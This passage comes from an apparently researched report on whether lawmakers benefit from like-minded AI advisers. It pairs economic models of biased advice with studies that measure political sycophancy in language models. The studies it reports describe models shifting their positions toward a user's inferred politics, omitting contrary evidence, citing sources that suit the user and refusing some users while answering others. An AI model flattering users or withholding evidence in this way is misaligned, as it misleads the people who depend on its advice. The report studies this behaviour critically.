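and she votes no. Out of 100 such bills, 80 are good and 20 are bad, and this adviser rejects four of the good ones and eight of the bad ones. By following it, Ito avoids eight mistakes and makes four new ones, so she is right 84 times instead of 80.

| Adviser | Says yes to good bills | Says yes to bad bills | Her belief after a yes | Her belief after a no | Correct votes |
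|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 92% | 57% | 80% |
| Leans her way | 95% | 60% | 86% | 33% | 84% |
| Near-total flatterer | 99% | 97% | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| Leans the other way | 40% | 5% | 97% | 72% | 80% |

Ito starts with odds of four to one that the bill is good, so a "no" changes her vote only if the adviser is more than four times as likely to reject a bad bill as a good one. The adviser that leans her way is eight times as likely (40 per cent against 5), so its "no" changes her vote. The neutral one is only three times as likely, and the one that leans the other way only 1.6 times, because it rejects most good bills too. The flatterer almost never rejects a bill, but it is also only three times as likely to reject a bad bill as a good one, so its "no" doesn't change her vote either.

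Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, explain the result as delegation. If Ito acts on a bare yes or no, she has in effect handed her vote to the adviser, so she wants one that requires the same strength of evidence as she would. In their model, the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, with a higher average for good bills than for bad ones. With evidence just good enough for a neutral adviser to be right 75 per cent of the time, an adviser that lowered its bar until it passed 95 per cent of good bills would also pass 62 per cent of bad ones. That is almost the same as the second row of the table. If Ito read this evidence herself, with her 80 per cent prior, she would pass 96 per cent of good bills and 64 per cent of bad ones. The like-minded adviser has hardly any more information than the neutral one, but it is more useful to her because it applies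 a standard close to her own.

### When the advantage disappears

The like-minded adviser is best only for members who are fairly confident. The next table shows how often a member votes correctly if her prior is accurate and she ignores any adviser that would make her more likely to vote wrongly.

| Prior that the bill is good | No advice | Neutral | Leans toward yes | Leans toward no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
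| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 73% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 78.5% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With these numbers, the neutral adviser is best for a lawmaker who is between 36 and 64 per cent sure. The adviser that leans toward yes is best between 64 and 89 per cent, and above 89 per cent none of the three advisers can change her vote.

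The choice of adviser also depends on the stakes. If passing a bad bill did three times the harm of losing a good one, Ito should vote yes only when she was more than 75 per cent sure, and the neutral adviser's "no" would now change her vote. If each good bill lost counts as 1 and each bad bill passed as 3, her losses over 100 bills would be 60 with no advice, 40 with the like-minded adviser and 35 with the neutral one. A member who leans toward a bill but is especially worried about passing a bad one needs a stricter adviser than her leaning alone would suggest.

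The argument also assumes that the adviser gives a verdict without the evidence behind it. If a neutral chatbot told Ito how strong the evidence was, she could apply her own standard and would have no reason to prefer a like-minded one. The case for a like-minded adviser is therefore strongest when a hurried member asks only how to vote. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that no rational listener can gain from an adviser that distorts what it found, so Calvert's argument does not support a system that reports a 45 per cent share of new jobs to Ito as 65 per cent.

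Advisers often share more than a verdict but less than all their evidence. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models an adviser that has many true examples and can share only one. If its aims differ even slightly from the listener's, it tends to pick an extreme example. The listener can correct for the direction of the slant, but extreme examples are a less precise guide to the truth. When extreme examples are common enough, the listener may prefer a poorly informed ally to an expert with different aims. The ally's advantage comes from shared aims, and it disappears if the expert can commit in advance to a rule for choosing examples. A developer could build such a rule into a chatbot, but Ito would have to trust the developer's claim that it had done so.

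A sceptic can be the better choice when advisers cannot make false claims but may fail to report something. Suppose a friendly adviser produces proof for 70 per cent of good bills and against 30 per cent of bad ones, while a sceptic produces proof for 30 per cent of good bills and against 70 per cent of bad ones. Both otherwise stay silent. Ito will vote yes unless somebody proves the bill is bad, so only that proof can change her vote. She is right 86 per cent of the time with the friendly adviser and 94 per cent with the sceptic.

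People don't reliably make this distinction. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel tested it experimentally in *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (2021). Whether participants should have consulted a source that leaned toward their prior belief or against it depended on the kind of bias. Many sought confirmation regardless, and a smaller number sought contradiction. A member's preference for a like-minded chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it is useful to her for the reason Calvert gives.

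### When her confidence is misplaced

So far Ito's 80 per cent has been accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues note that catering to people with different preferences makes them better off, but catering to people with different priors may not, because some of those priors must be wrong.

Tuning an adviser to a member's politics can harm a mildly overconfident member and help a more overconfident one. Suppose that only half of the bills Ito likes are good. If she is 70 per cent sure that each one is good, she would follow either adviser, and she picks the like-minded one because she expects to be right 78.5 per cent of the time instead of 75. She is actually right 67.5 per cent of the time, whereas with the neutral adviser she would have been right 75 per cent of the time. If she is 80 per cent sure, she ignores the neutral adviser, always votes yes and is right half the time. She would follow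 the like-minded adviser, which would raise that to 67.5 per cent.

Over time the benefit may wear off. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, shows that people who prefer like-minded advisers and get only coarse advice from them mostly hear their priors confirmed, which can polarise opinion and slow learning. If information is costly, the bias can become permanent. In the wage-bill example, one "yes" raises Ito's confidence that the bill is good from 80 to 86 per cent, and a second, from a similar adviser with fresh evidence, raises it to 91. A "no" from a third would then lower it only to 56, so she would still vote yes. For 36 per cent of bad bills, the first two advisers would both say yes. Meanwhile, a colleague who starts at 20 per cent and consults an adviser that leans toward no could drop to 14 per cent on the same middling evidence.

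### Foreign policy and sceptical parliaments

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's harmful consequences before she acts, in a way a neutral adviser cannot. If a defence minister who has backed every previous intervention opposes the next one, the prime minister has good reason to ask why. Myers illustrates the idea with three historical decisions and argues that it matters most to leaders who will have to answer for foreign policy mistakes.

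A leader who will be blamed for a failed war but not for a missed opportunity may be better off with a neutral adviser. She resembles the member in the wage-bill example for whom a bad bill does triple harm, and that member did better with the neutral adviser. She needs less convincing, though the hawk's warning is still the most convincing one she could get.

Calvert's argument leaves open whether an adviser would choose to give honest warnings. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) built a game in which advisers say whatever serves their own ends. A project is worth p + ε to the policy maker, where p is how much she favours it at the outset and ε is unknown to her. In this example, ε is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If she drops the project, she gets 0. Each adviser knows ε and has his own predisposition.

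Suppose her predisposition, p, is 0.6. An adviser with no predisposition says no whenever ε is below 0. She learns from his "no" that ε averages −0.5, so the project is still worth 0.1 to her on average and she goes ahead. An adviser whose predisposition is also 0.6 says no only when ε is below −0.6. Then ε averages −0.8, the project is worth −0.2 to her and she drops it. Her expected payoff is 0.64 with this adviser. With the neutral one it is 0.60, the same as with no advice. The best adviser in this game is always the one whose predisposition matches hers.

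That changes if a sceptical parliament must approve the project. When the like-minded adviser says yes, ε averages only 0.2, enough to persuade a median member whose predisposition is −0.2 or higher. When a neutral adviser says yes, the average is 0.5, enough to persuade a median member with a predisposition as low as −0.5. Letterie and Swank find that when parliament is sceptical enough, the policy maker should choose an adviser somewhat closer to the median member, even though she learns less from him. Ito may face the same choice with an AI adviser, because its endorsement will do little to persuade colleagues who know that it leans her way.

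### Why an adviser who disagrees may work harder

In all of these examples the adviser already has the evidence. In practice someone has to find it, and an adviser who agrees with Ito may not bother. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser who shares the principal's aims but has a different prior. He decides how hard to look for evidence, and would rather do less. He can show her any evidence he finds or claim to have found none, but he cannot fake it. When the adviser's effort is fixed, a like-minded one is best, because he shows her everything he finds.

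If an adviser chooses his own effort, disagreement gives him a reason to work. Suppose Ito's best guess at the right subsidy rate is 40 per cent of the wage and her adviser's is 50, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study exists that is as informative as each one's current belief, so reading it would move both halfway to its figure and leave them 5 points apart. A like-minded adviser would value the study for reducing the variance from 100 to 50, a gain of 50. The dissenting adviser gets that gain too, but he also thinks Ito is wrong by 10 points and expects the study to cut her error to 5. That lowers the squared error by another 100 − 25 = 75, so finding the study is worth 125 to him, two and a half times what it is worth to the like-minded adviser.

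The adviser has a further incentive to look for evidence if only he knows whether he found any. Ito realises that he would be tempted to hide a study that favoured a lower rate, so when he shows her nothing, she lowers her rate a little. He can avoid this only by finding a study he is willing to show her.

He puts in more effort, but he also hides some evidence. In this example, he would conceal any study that would lower her rate by up to 10 points from the one she would choose if he showed her nothing. He would reveal a study that would lower it further, because even he would think her rate too high without it. As the disagreement approaches zero, the loss from hidden evidence shrinks faster than the gain from extra effort. Che and Kartik therefore prove that a principal always does better with an adviser who disagrees with her slightly than with one who shares her prior exactly.

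A difference in aims does not have the same effect. An adviser who shares Ito's prior but wants a higher subsidy has no reason to expect the evidence to bring her closer to his view, so the prospect of persuading her does not motivate him to look for it. An adviser may also be less motivated if Ito lets him decide, because he no longer has to convince her. This makes the two theories hard to combine, since in Calvert's argument Ito benefits by doing what the adviser recommends.

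*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to employ partisans. Suppose a party can't observe how hard an investigator works and can reward him only according to its final decision. If he finds a strong argument for expanding a programme and an equally strong one for cutting it, the party leaves the programme alone, as it would if he had found nothing. Once he has one argument, he therefore gains little by looking for the other. Two advocates, one rewarded for expansion and the other for cuts, both have an incentive to keep looking. Each will conceal what hurts his own side, but his opponent has a strong incentive to find it. *Partisan Advocates*, an extension of this work, concludes that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial investigators, especially when they argue against each other.

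### An assistant that ranks the options differently

A more recent argument for disagreement concerns AI directly and does not depend on effort. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that narrows a long list of options to a few and leaves the final choice to a person who sometimes misjudges her own preferences.

In one example, a driver likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3, but one time in ten she mistakenly ranks route 2 above route 1. An assistant with exactly her preferences offers her routes 1 and 2, so she chooses wrongly one time in ten. An assistant that ranks route 3 above route 2 offers her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those two, so she always gets her favourite. If only the best option has any value to the user, her ideal assistant puts that option first and the others in the reverse of her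 order.

This supports disagreement only in a narrow sense, because the helpful assistant still agrees with the user about which option is best. Song and colleagues prove that moving the user's top option down the list always hurts her. Disagreeing about options that are nearly as good also tends to hurt, as does most disagreement when the user is very error-prone. Rival amendments to a wage bill may well be close in value, and a member could reasonably want to compare the two strongest. Song and colleagues also say their assumption about people misjudging their own preferences suits film recommendations or everyday writing better than political opinions.

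Giving everyone in a chamber the same assistant may hurt members with unusual preferences. If 99 per cent of users have one set of preferences and 1 per cent have completely different ones, the assistant that maximises total benefit will serve the majority and may leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. Adding a little randomness to what it offers can sometimes make everyone better off than they would be without the assistant.

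### Which of these incentives an AI adviser has

Che and Kartik's adviser works harder because he believes Ito is wrong and cares what she decides. A chatbot's effort depends on its training, how much computing the developer allows for each answer and what she asks it to do, so giving it a different prior would not make it search longer. A developer could try to create the same motive by rewarding a system for changing users' minds, but the reward would have to depend on whether the evidence was genuine. Che and Kartik's adviser can only hide evidence, whereas language models also invent it, as Lucau and Voicu found with article numbers.

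Advocacy is easier to imitate. Ito's office could ask one copy of a model for the best evidence for the bill and another for the best evidence against it, at almost no cost. The copies would cover both sides, but neither would gain anything by winning, so Dewatripont and Tirole's reason for expecting advocates to be diligent would not apply. The copies would probably also overlook the same things, which human opponents are less likely to do.

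Calvert's argument requires much less of an AI system, because it doesn't depend on effort or ambition. The system only has to set its bar near Ito's and say no when the evidence falls below it. But if users rate answers that agree with them more highly, and developers train on those ratings, the system may learn to approve whatever the user already favours, good or bad. The like-minded adviser in the first table would then become the flatterer in the third row.

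Ito would find it hard to tell from experience whether she had the useful adviser or the flatterer. Over 100 bills that she favoured, the useful adviser would advise against about 12 and the flatterer against one or two. To judge whether those objections were sound, she would also have to know which of the bills were really bad, and she may never learn that about a bill that failed. A tester could tell which adviser it was much faster by asking the system about past bills whose effects are known.

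## How far language models fit political answers to the user

Ito's chatbot could be Calvert's useful adviser or the flatterer, depending on how its answers change once it has picked up her politics. Researchers have measured this in dozens of models, focusing mostly on American politics. Nearly every model shifts toward the user on at least some questions. Some mainly change their wording, while others take a different side, leave out inconvenient facts or decline to answer certain users.

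### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of adding another one. Sycophancy seems to come mostly from the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Timoneda (2026) describes this stage in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The model writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly.

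Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model learns this preference along with their preference for clear and accurate answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that satisfy both. Past a certain point, further training to increase the predicted ratings makes answers worse by the standard the ratings were meant to capture. Political questions are especially vulnerable to this problem because a rater checking a sum can mark down a pleasing wrong answer, but has no answer key for whether a subsidy is worth its cost.

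Developers also write rules about political answers, add hidden instructions and filter the model's output. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these steps produced a given behaviour. None of the experiments below compares the same model before and after training on ratings, so they measure political tailoring but don't establish its cause.

### How a model learns the user's politics

A user can reveal her politics by naming her party, giving an opinion or asking questions over several weeks. Many chatbots also have a memory, a set of notes about the user that the system adds to later conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT infers demographic details and keeps users' opinions and preferences through its memory and custom instructions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that the system has much more control than the user over what goes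 into memory.

A chatbot can infer a user's politics from their opinion on one issue. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users discussed a single issue, such as abortion, without mentioning a party or calling themselves liberal or conservative. When they asked to be placed on a political scale from 0 to 10, all six chatbots put them in the right order.

Real conversation histories give weaker clues to a user's politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use the study's chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. The students made an average of 90 queries each. Two models then described each student's politics from that history. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45 per cent.

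The models also explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, once with the student's history and once without it, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the history made no significant difference on average. But the more accurately a model had inferred a student's politics, the more the history moved its explanations toward the student's views. Each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale raised the match, rated on a four-point scale, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. These effects are small, but the students' histories were mostly about coursework, health and everyday chores, and a legislator who drafts speeches and asks about bills would reveal much more.

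Memory had a larger effect, at least on personal advice. Jain and colleagues took ten disputes from an online forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Adding a short profile distilled from a student's history raised the share of answers that found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full history instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. They did not test profiles on political questions.

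### Which side the model takes

Language models shift their answers toward the user's politics most when they have to choose a side. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models in April 2026. Most questions came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, so they could check whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. For the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, they varied one opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

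| What the prompt reveals about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range over six models) | Models expecting that the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

(The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions. It gives the average share of responses.)

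The conservative sentence moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side, while the progressive sentence changed the models' answers much less. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the conservative shift was eight times as large, based on the average distance between the models' answers and each party's. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of questions, which shifted by 28 to 62 percentage points with the conservative sentence and 10 to 17 with the progressive one.

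They explain the asymmetry mainly as a ceiling effect. A model that already answers like a Democrat has little room to move further left, and the models that leaned furthest left did move least to the left and most to the right. That pattern fits their explanation, but it is based on six models, and it would also appear if the conservative sentence moved every model to roughly the same position for some other reason.

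Other experiments suggest that the asymmetry depends on the model and the topic. In Timoneda's test on abortion, GPT-5.5 moved about as far for strongly liberal users as for strongly conservative ones, while Grok 4.3 adjusted only to conservatives. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes research in Japanese in which models leaned toward the ruling party by default and moved substantially toward any stance the user stated.

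If the ceiling explanation is right, lawmakers who agree with the model's default answer would get almost the same answer as an anonymous user, while those on the other side would get a heavily tailored one.

Researchers disagree about what the models' default answers represent. Many audits have found that language models lean left, and Törnberg and Schimmel found the same when the prompt revealed nothing about the asker. But they argue that models still infer who is asking from such a prompt. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of the responses described a researcher, pollster or academic. The apparent lean might therefore be partly sycophancy toward the kind of person the models assume is asking.

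One of Törnberg and Schimmel's own checks weakens the argument that the models lean Democratic mostly because they answer as if an academic were asking. They replaced the unnamed asker with an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a postal survey. On the 30 most partisan questions, none of these changed the models' scores by more than 0.035, whereas a conservative Republican asker changed them by 0.47. If an assumed academic asker accounted for most of the lean, specifying a retiree should have reduced it more, unless the models also treat retirees as wanting Democratic answers. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean might persist under a truly neutral prompt, but they doubt that anyone can write one.

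A legislature can test an AI adviser for tailoring by checking whether it gives every member the same account, which doesn't require deciding where the political centre lies.

The opening sentence is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains at most part of the shift. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) avoided the ambiguity by giving models a short biography of the user and then an ordinary survey question, and they still found a shift. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points in the models with downloadable weights that they analysed, and was 0.61 and 0.68 in two closed models. The biographies also varied race, gender, age and education, but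 those had very little effect.

The same thing happens outside the English-speaking world. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models and found that all of them moved toward the user's side. The answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed most on subjects such as public safety and the economy, which would include a wage subsidy. Model size alone did not explain why some models shifted more than others.

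### When a member disagrees with her party

When a lawmaker breaks with her party on a bill, her party and her opinion become conflicting cues for a language model. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two cues separately on 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short invented news item that gave evidence for both sides. In one item, investment in new renewable energy projects rose 22 per cent and manufacturers' compliance costs rose 12 per cent after stricter air-quality rules.

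Each model wrote a comment of up to 200 words on the news item. Depending on the condition, the prompt included a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three language models, two of which were among the 13 being tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

A description of the user was enough to move all 13 models toward the position they associated with that type of person. The gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing descriptions was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and only 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. A stated opinion also moved most models, but often different ones. Llama 3.3 70B, among the least responsive to descriptions, had the largest gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing opinions, at 10.3 points. Qwen3-32B barely moved, and Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. A test that used only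 stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as fairly resistant to sycophancy. Across the 13 models, those with larger gaps for descriptions tended to have smaller gaps for opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings.

Giving both cues shifted answers less than the sum of the two separate shifts. When the cues conflicted, the label sometimes had the larger effect. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved nearly seven points to the right for a user described as a committed conservative who had just argued for the left-wing position. Such a model could steer a conservative member who favoured the wage bill back toward her party's usual line, which would neither flatter her nor serve her aims. The judging models' ratings agreed less when both cues were present, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

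Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user's cues then moved their answers. Giving a party's assistant the party's outlook may therefore do little to stop it adjusting its answers to each member who uses it.

### Wording and emphasis

A member can also signal her politics through the words she uses for the bill. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The pairs covered ten contentious subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every subject in every country. Changing the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale across ten models. It reversed which side the model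 supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models.

Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. For example, one version of an immigration question stressed pressure on public services and the other stressed economic growth. In the multiple-choice format, the two versions were separate statements, so some of the difference may reflect agreement with each statement rather than a change of view on policy.

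These effects require no profile or memory. If Ito asks about "help for the long-term unemployed" and Berg asks about "handouts to employers", a system with no other information about them may still give them different answers.

Sometimes a model changes only the presentation of its answer to fit the user's politics. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), answers about healthcare had similar content whether or not the user named a party, but their order, emphasis and wording differed. For example, models used "lowering costs" for Republicans and "affordability" for Democrats. These differences may influence a hurried reader, but she still gets the main facts.

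### Facts and arguments left out

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on omissions. Their judging models flagged every comment that presented one side's facts or arguments but left out the other's. They also flagged comments that ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one.

| What the prompt included about the user | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one side as the only defensible one |
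|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political description | 20% | 30% |
| Stated opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

The omitted evidence was in a short news item in the prompt, so the models didn't have to find or remember it. They showed fewer of these visible faults when given only a description of the user's politics than when given a stated opinion, even though the description clearly shifted the overall lean of their answers. Fu and colleagues note that this makes sycophancy toward an identity harder to detect. La Banca describes the same kind of omission in Brazil, where the models' answers left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's side, though what they did say was not factually wrong.

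An adviser that searches for evidence can omit things at an earlier stage, when it chooses its sources. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, keeping the search results the same and changing only a short memory about the user. When the memory recorded that the user preferred a certain publisher, the models were 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among their first three sources, though this is arguably just following the user's wishes.

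A memory that the user was a Republican also shifted the citations to the right, though it recorded no such wish. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media did the same, and it raised the citation of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. The size of that increase varied a good deal between models.

Of all these changes, omitting facts can damage a decision most. If the chatbot recommends a yes but reports that 45 per cent of the subsidised jobs were new, Ito can ignore the recommendation and apply her own 30 per cent threshold. If it describes the figure too favourably, she still has the figure. If it refuses to answer, she at least knows to look elsewhere. But if it never mentions a second study that found only 20 per cent, she cannot tell from the answer that anything is missing.

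A sycophantic adviser is also most likely to leave out evidence against the bill. Ito needs that evidence most, because she already leans toward yes and no other evidence could change her vote.

A simple calculation shows how much less reassuring the adviser's silence becomes. Suppose that half of all bills have an important study against them and that an adviser fails to mention such a study 9 per cent of the time. If Ito hears of no contrary study, the chance that one exists is

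(0.5 × 0.09) / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.08.

The chance rises to 22 per cent with an omission rate of 28 per cent, and to 28 per cent with a rate of 39 per cent. These omission rates are the ones in the table, on the simplifying assumption that every omission favours the user's side. If Ito knew the rate, she could be more cautious, but she still couldn't work out what the missing study had found. Berg's adviser, adjusting to his doubts, might well mention the study, and Ito would then learn of it only if Berg brought it up.

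### Refusing some users and answering others

Timoneda analysed refusals as a separate outcome, whereas most audits discard them or score them as centrist answers. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed their views over several turns, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without taking a position. The next table gives the results for whether abortion should be legal, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

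| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | none |

(The averages cover only answers that took a position. Those for Claude rest on just 65 answers and are left out.)

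GPT-5.5 answered almost all users and adjusted its answers for nearly all of them. DeepSeek usually declined, but when it answered, it gave strong conservatives and liberals nearly opposite views. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of its answers to those conservatives leaned toward legal abortion and others against it, so it was not simply agreeing with them. If Timoneda had scored refusals as 5, most of these systems would have looked centrist.

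The figures for systems that rarely answered are less reliable, because the few users who got an answer may have been unusual. As a severe check, Timoneda assigned every refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, the pattern then held only for GPT-5.5.

A conversation that ends in a refusal may still have leaned toward the user earlier. Before users asked the direct question, DeepSeek and Mistral had replied to four statements of the users' views, and each reply leaned further toward the user than the last. After the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. If Ito spent ten minutes talking through a bill and then asked for a verdict, she might get replies that agreed with her throughout, followed by a careful refusal.

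All six systems moved toward the user's opinion on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This included Gemma, which had refused every question about abortion. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on politics results from developers' choices, not from an inability to tailor answers.

Those choices can change from one version to the next. When tested in February 2026, Grok 3 took a position on abortion in a minority of cases, and those answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3, tested in July, no longer adjusted its answers for liberals but still did for conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed most of the change.

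### Where models hold firm

Models tailor much less when a question has a well-established answer. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost identical answers on whether climate change is serious and caused by humans, and all of these answers were close to the scientific consensus. All six systems condemned Nazism just as firmly when the user had expressed sympathy for it. A test on vaccine safety had similar results. Timoneda argues that models have less reason to hedge on these questions because developers can defend a firm answer with evidence or a widely shared moral norm.

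Two systems were less consistent on climate. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics, but almost always took one with other users. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Each repeated request for a direct answer moved Grok 0.85 points closer to the consensus on average.

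In Brazil, the answers to left-wing and right-wing users were also more alike on corruption, justice and democratic institutions than on the economy. The Campinas researchers suggest this may reflect safeguards developers added to prevent misinformation about the democratic system.

This consistency would protect legislators on only part of what they vote on. A climate bill depends partly on the physics of warming, where most systems give the same answer whatever the user's politics, and partly on how a carbon price would affect jobs and household bills, where the evidence is less settled. The evidence on the share of new jobs under the wage bill is also less settled. A good answer would report a few imperfect studies and how far they disagree, which leaves a system plenty of room to pick the studies that suit the user.

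### How well the results apply to lawmakers

Answers to survey questions are weak evidence of how a model would advise a lawmaker on a bill. The models Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually had to reply with a single letter, which forced a choice that a longer answer could avoid. They were also asked for their own views, whereas a lawmaker may want a recommendation that fits her aims. Adapting a recommendation to those aims could be good advice, but changing the estimate of how many jobs a bill would create could not. Only a few of these experiments examined facts or sources, and none measured whether a model changed a number to fit the user.

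Most of the experiments with longer answers used language models to score them, including some of the models being tested. When Fu and colleagues had people rate 100 of the comments, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.63, which supports the general pattern more than the exact figures. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found closer agreement, 0.85. But in that study's open-ended answers, loaded terms reversed the model's position in 7.8 to 20.5 per cent of question pairs, depending on which model judged them.

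Apart from Jain and colleagues' students, the users were invented and tended to state their politics in a sentence or two. Real lawmakers might give subtler clues, but many more of them. Fu and colleagues think their single exchanges probably understate the effect in longer conversations. Timoneda cites research in which argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

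The results may also date quickly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested two of the newer systems, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, neither of which is its developer's flagship. Both adjusted to a stated ideology, but less than the models with downloadable weights did. In multiple-choice questions, changing loaded terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9 per cent of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5's in less than 1 per cent. Claude initially refused 17.9 per cent of the questions that came with a biography. The newer closed models differ from the others in much more than age, so the comparison doesn't show that tailoring is declining over time.

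There appears to be no published test in which the users were lawmakers or their staff. Lucau and Voicu used real bills but did not vary the user, and AlgorithmWatch's two emails to German party offices differed in more than the party. A better test would give a model a real bill and a fixed file of studies, some favourable and some not, and change only the party of the member asking. Researchers would then record which studies the model mentioned to each member, what figures it reported and how it advised the member to vote.

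## What flattering or tailored advice does to people's decisions

A chatbot that slants its answers to suit Ito changes her decision only to the extent that she believes it. If she knows that it flatters everyone, she can discount what it tells her. Researchers have run several large experiments on how people respond to flattering chatbots, and the results seem to conflict. In one, people who began on opposite sides made more similar choices after a chat. In others, people came away with more extreme political views, or more certain that they had been right in a quarrel.

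### A listener who expects flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) offer a simple model in which flattery does less damage than most people would expect. An adviser has an honest but imperfect signal, s, of the state and sends a message, m, to each of two users who lean in opposite directions. Its payoff from each message is −(m − s)² + 2βdm. The first term penalises misstating the signal. The second rewards taking the user's side, where d is +1 for one user and −1 for the other, and β measures how sycophantic the adviser is. The adviser's best message is m = s + βd, the honest signal plus a push of size β toward the user's side.

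Suppose Ito expects 55 per cent of the subsidised jobs to be new, Berg expects 35 per cent, and the adviser's signal is the regional trial's 45 per cent. In units of 10 percentage points, they start 2 apart. Neither knows β exactly, but both have used chatbots before and expect an average push of β̄. Ito takes that amount off the figure she hears, and Berg adds it to his. Each then averages the corrected message with his or her prior, giving the message a weight of w:

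Ito's estimate = (1 − w) × her prior + w × [s + (β − β̄)]

Berg's estimate = (1 − w) × his prior + w × [s − (β − β̄)]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes s, so the gap between them changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap].

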